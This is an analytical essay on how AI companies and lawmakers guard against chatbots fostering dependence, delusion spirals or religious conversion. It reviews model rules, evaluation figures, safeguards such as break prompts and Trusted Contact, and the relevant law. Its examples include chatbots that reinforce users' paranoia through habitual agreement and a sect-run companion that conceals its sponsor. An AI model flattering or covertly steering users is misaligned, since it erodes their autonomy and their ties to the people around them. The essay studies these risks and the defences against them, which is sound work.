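A company whose chatbot does badly in such tests can retrain the model, change the app around it or bring another person into the conversation. Most existing safeguards aim to prevent suicide, psychosis and unhealthy dependence. Several also act on the conditions that Lofland and Stark thought were necessary for conversion, but nobody appears to have tested whether these safeguards make conversion less likely.

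### The rules companies write for their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets Claude change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic calls it "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. That test would flag Martin's chatbot, which concealed that a sect was behind it, but could easily miss Joel's, because an assistant that agrees out of habit has no secret purpose to disclose.

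Anthropic accepts forms of dependence on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". This test suits someone who wants working code without learning to program, but it works less well for a convert, who may reflect by the standards of the new worldview. Anthropic makes Claude wary of promoting its own views because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards one view could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

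OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, whether by manipulation, selective emphasis or refusing to discuss a subject. OpenAI explains that "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity".

Some of these rules are firmer than others. Nobody can override OpenAI's rule that a model must not undermine a user's human relationships, but a company building a product on the model can switch off its neutrality. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and a user who asks for its opinion gets a one-sided answer without necessarily knowing why. A sect could use the same freedom to build Martin's companion, although the model should still refuse to turn him against his daughter. OpenAI can act against developers who deceive people, but only if it detects the deception.

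Models do not always follow the rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts and found that GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance. The prompts are also simple and everyday, and the test does not yet include longer conversations, so the scores don't show whether a model would do better or worse in the third month of nightly talks with someone like Nadia.

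### Limits on attachment

To limit emotional bonds with users, OpenAI tells its models not to flirt unprompted, claim a special connection with the user or present themselves as a substitute for other people. If a user is thinking of dropping all their friends because the friends never understand them, OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge the hurt and suggest telling the friends about it. It forbids a reply that agrees that people let you down and offers the chatbot's company instead. These rules could reduce the risk of conversion by weakening the user's bond with the chatbot and by keeping people around who might question a new belief.

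There is some evidence that training changes a model's replies. OpenAI reports that, in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Automated graders compared the updated model with the previous GPT-5.

| Difficult conversations about | Previous GPT-5: replies that met OpenAI's standard | Updated GPT-5 |
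|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |

These gains probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score low. Even a new model that was no better overall would have done better on some of them, for the same reason that the extreme moral ratings in Teng and colleagues' study tended to moderate.

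Better replies also don't show that users kept their friends. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used a colder chatbot did not see more of their friends and family than people who used a warm one. The trial does support limiting a chatbot's claims to have feelings, because people who used versions that made such claims became more convinced that AI is conscious. Those versions were also warmer in other ways, however, which may have contributed to the effect.

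The obvious drawback is less comfort for users. A lonely person told to call a friend may feel rejected, and may have no friend to call. Toning down an effusive companion could also increase attachment, because participants in the trial grew most attached to the moderately friendly version. However, less warm models may be more accurate. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites Oxford research in which training models to be warm made them less reliable.

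### Interrupting long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. It had already withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and in August 2025 it began suggesting breaks during long sessions (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). A pop-up asks whether this is a good time to stop, and one of its two buttons reads "Keep chatting".

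OpenAI appears to have published no figures on whether people take the breaks. A pause might help someone who has been awake all night, but it does little about a habit that lasts for months. OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention, yet it treats people returning daily as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Lofland and Stark thought daily contact turned verbal converts into total ones.

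A more direct approach is to make the chatbot less sycophantic. OpenAI tells its models not to change a factual answer to suit the user's opinion. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to the rules also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In Dohnány and colleagues' example, a less sycophantic chatbot would point out that coworkers who go to lunch without someone may have forgotten to ask.

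Their simulation can also show how much less sycophantic a chatbot would have to be. Let *p* be the share of their own previous paranoia that the user carries into the next message, *q* the chatbot's share, and *r* how strongly the chatbot picks up the user's paranoia, which was 0.450 in the simulation. The chatbot's influence on the user was 0.374. The two rules given earlier then imply that paranoia fades only if:

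(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) > 0.374 × *r*

The table keeps *p* at 0.8, the invented value that produced a spiral before.

| Change to the chatbot | *q* | *r* | Left side | Right side | Paranoia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.450 | 0.04 | 0.168 | Grows |
| Picks up half as much from the user | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.04 | 0.084 | Grows |
| Carries nothing forward | 0 | 0.450 | 0.20 | 0.168 | Fades |
| Picks up half as much and carries less forward | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.084 | Fades |

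Halving the sycophancy stops the spiral here only if the carryover is also smaller. Even then, paranoia falls by only about 3 per cent with each exchange. The values of *p* and *q* are invented and the user was simulated, so these numbers only illustrate how the safeguards interact. They do fit Mehta and colleagues' finding that chatbots sustained delusions mostly by staying consistent with what they had already written.

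One way to reduce carryover is to limit memory. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced controls that let parents switch off memory and chat history on a teenager's account. But the chatbot then also forgets useful things, including any earlier sign that the user was in trouble. A determined user can still restore the old material, as one person in the Stanford transcripts did with a ritual message.

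OpenAI has also tried giving ChatGPT more memory of earlier signs of danger. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about these signs written by a separate model. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant that spanned several conversations, safe replies improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. Within single long conversations, OpenAI's updates improved them by 50 and 16 per cent respectively. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90.

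The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could carry a misunderstanding into later conversations. They also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not include someone's new belief that spirits cause every setback.

A check on drift could catch this without judging the belief. The company would periodically put the user's latest question to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier conversation. If the fresh copy found no hidden messages in a receipt while the copy in the conversation kept finding them, the system could start again from the fresh answer. This requires extra computing, and some differences between the answers are legitimate, because a chatbot should take into account what a user tells it. Evaluators would need to measure how often the check interrupted ordinary conversations.

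Such a check would be especially useful where a chatbot speaks from inside a belief system. Anthropic lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, since the context makes the assumption clear and the user can ask. That is sensible for one question, but some of Smith and Stewart's recruits came to believe in spirit messages after many discussions of this kind. After a hundred readings, Claude should probably bring up whether tarot works without waiting to be asked.

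### Help in a crisis without taking over

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to point people in crisis towards human help and moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimates that its models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm that it had selected because they were likely to go wrong. This is encouraging, but better replies do not show that more people got help.

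OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the safeguard closest to restoring outside ties. An adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. They may send the contact a short message that gives the general reason for concern but no transcript.

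This might have helped the woman in NPR's report, who confided only in ChatGPT. But she would have had to nominate someone beforehand, and people who hide their distress may be the least likely to do that. OpenAI reported no results when it introduced the feature.

A second safeguard is to avoid making major decisions for people. When someone asks whether to leave a partner, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and help them weigh the options without giving a verdict. A confident answer could affect more than the relationship, since someone who leaves a marriage may also lose the person most likely to object to a new belief.

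The rule works badly for people who need a plain answer. A chatbot should tell someone whose partner is violent that they are in danger, not only ask how they feel. The rule also does little about gradual influence. Nadia may never ask whether to convert, but she may ask how to pray, then why her prayers go unanswered, then whether her sister's doubts are a test. Each answer can lead her towards the faith without recommending it.

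### Delay before commitment

No major company appears to have a safeguard designed for public commitment. The closest is OpenAI's example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants to fly to Iceland the next day. The model should suggest resting and talking to a professional or someone the user trusts, rather than just listing cheap flights.

A similar safeguard could apply when someone who seems well asks for help with an act that is hard to undo, such as resigning, giving away savings or announcing a new faith to their family. The chatbot would ask once whether the decision could wait a week, which parts of it could not be reversed, and who might disagree, and would then help. A delay gives people time to doubt before they feel, as Laughead did, that they no longer can.

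The evidence that delay helps is indirect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the effects of a single persuasive conversation faded with time, so waiting could weaken a conviction that rests on one conversation. But someone who spends a week's delay talking to the same chatbot may end up more convinced, so the delay would need to include time away from the chatbot or advice from someone else.

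Waiting can also do harm. A person escaping an abusive sect may have only one chance to leave, and a chatbot should not slow them down for the sake of consistency. In ordinary cases, though, it should ask someone leaving a religion the same questions it asks someone joining one. Otherwise the pause favors whatever the company regards as normal.

### What the law covers

The law most relevant to manipulation is the EU's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that all the conditions must be met. The technique must materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The resulting behaviour must also cause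 significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The law firm Freshfields notes that the distortion need only be a likely effect, not an intended one, and that significant harm can be psychological or financial as well as physical. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, also recognizes harm that accumulates over time, so a slow change is not exempt. But Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the prohibition.

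Martin's sect would probably break this law if he lost his savings or his daughter, because it hid its identity and invented a deadline. Joel's assistant impaired his judgement, and violence would be a significant harm, but his case is harder because his lawyer would have to argue that the assistant's habit of agreeing with him was a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.

A second ban, on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, might protect Joel better. According to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, the vulnerability must come from age, disability, or social or economic situation. Joel has lost his home, which might qualify. Martin's grief alone might not qualify, although he is the more obvious target for a recruiter.

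Ana has no case under either ban. Someone whom a chatbot slowly and unintentionally led into a peaceful but demanding faith would not have one either. Joining a religion is not in itself a harm, and after six months of conversations it would be very hard to prove that the person would have decided differently without the chatbot. In principle, European law can apply to a slow, unintended change of worldview, but only when it ends in serious harm and meets the other conditions.

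American state laws on companion chatbots are more specific. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York requires operators to remind all users regularly, including adults, that a companion is not human. These notices would have done little for spiralists, who knew they were talking to an AI and believed it was conscious.

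Lawsuits against OpenAI rely on broader claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that its design was defective. OpenAI has denied causing his death. Other families and users have since filed similar cases, some of them over delusions. If the plaintiffs win, companies will have a stronger reason to prevent spirals like those in the Stanford transcripts. But these cases concern deaths and psychological injuries, which do not include an unwanted change of religion by itself.

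China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when these became extreme, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. They would not be allowed to design a service to replace social contact or control users' psychology. These provisions address bonds and intensive contact more directly than the American laws do, but they would also require companies to monitor how people feel.

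Britain's Online Safety Act, which the regulator Ofcom enforces, became law in 2023. As passed, it mainly covered search engines, pornography and services where users encounter one another's content, so it left out standalone chatbots that do none of these things. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Even then, the Act would not cover a lawful conversation in which an adult gradually adopts a new outlook.

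### Objections from freedom and privacy

Religious believers have reason to be wary of safeguards against conversion, since governments have often used them against unpopular minorities. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to change religion. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Jehovah's Witness whom Greek courts had convicted of proselytism after he visited a neighbour to discuss his faith. But the court distinguished bearing witness from improper pressure on people in distress or need.

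That distinction suits chatbots. A church should be free to run one that openly argues for its doctrine, and the same freedom gives people a claim to know who is trying to convert them. A company that blocks discussion of demanding religions, or warns users about Jehovah's Witnesses but not about equally strict Catholics, would interfere with the freedom it meant to protect. Comparing the chatbot's responses about different faiths would reveal this interference.

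Adults may also object that their beliefs are none of a chatbot's business. Someone who has studied Islam for two years and asks for help with the declaration of faith does not need to be asked whether they have slept. Anthropic's rules rightly lean toward respecting such choices. Claude may express concern about a risky choice but should respect that it is the person's own, and Anthropic does not treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. Pausing to ask such questions is easiest to justify when there are signs of mania, an invented deadline or a recent and uncharacteristic change, and the pause should end once the person has answered.

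Privacy is a more serious problem, because some safeguards require monitoring users' conversations. If a detector for worrying changes of belief wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million or more weekly users, and staff reviewed every case, they would needlessly look into the private lives of about 900,000 people a week. The company would also hold a list of people whose religion or politics was shifting, which a hostile government or an abusive husband might want. Trusted Contact avoids the worst of this because users opt in and the contact sees no transcript. Extending it from suicide to religion would be a mistake, since telling a father that his daughter is considering another faith could put her in danger.

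Companies can intrude less on users' privacy by monitoring the chatbot instead of the user. A drift check compares two replies from a model and need not record what the user believes. Tests with simulated users require no private conversations. Both methods would miss some people whom closer surveillance would find, but tracking everyone's convictions to protect their freedom of thought would do more damage than most of the conversions it prevented.

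Strict rules against influence could also prevent conversations that help people. The participants in Costello and colleagues' experiment had not asked GPT-4 Turbo to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, yet many benefited when it did. OpenAI's rules allow a model to say that a theory has no factual support, but it may press the point or argue against a user's opinion only if the user asks, and a member of an extremist movement may never ask.

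A chatbot can ask permission before trying to change someone's moral or ideological views. When someone repeats a false claim about migrants, it can correct the claim as it would any other factual error, then ask whether they want to hear the best case against the conclusion they drew from it. Some people will decline, including a few whom an uninvited argument might have persuaded. But a company that allows uninvited persuasion whenever it is sure it is right has no principled reason to deny the same permission to a sect that is equally sure.
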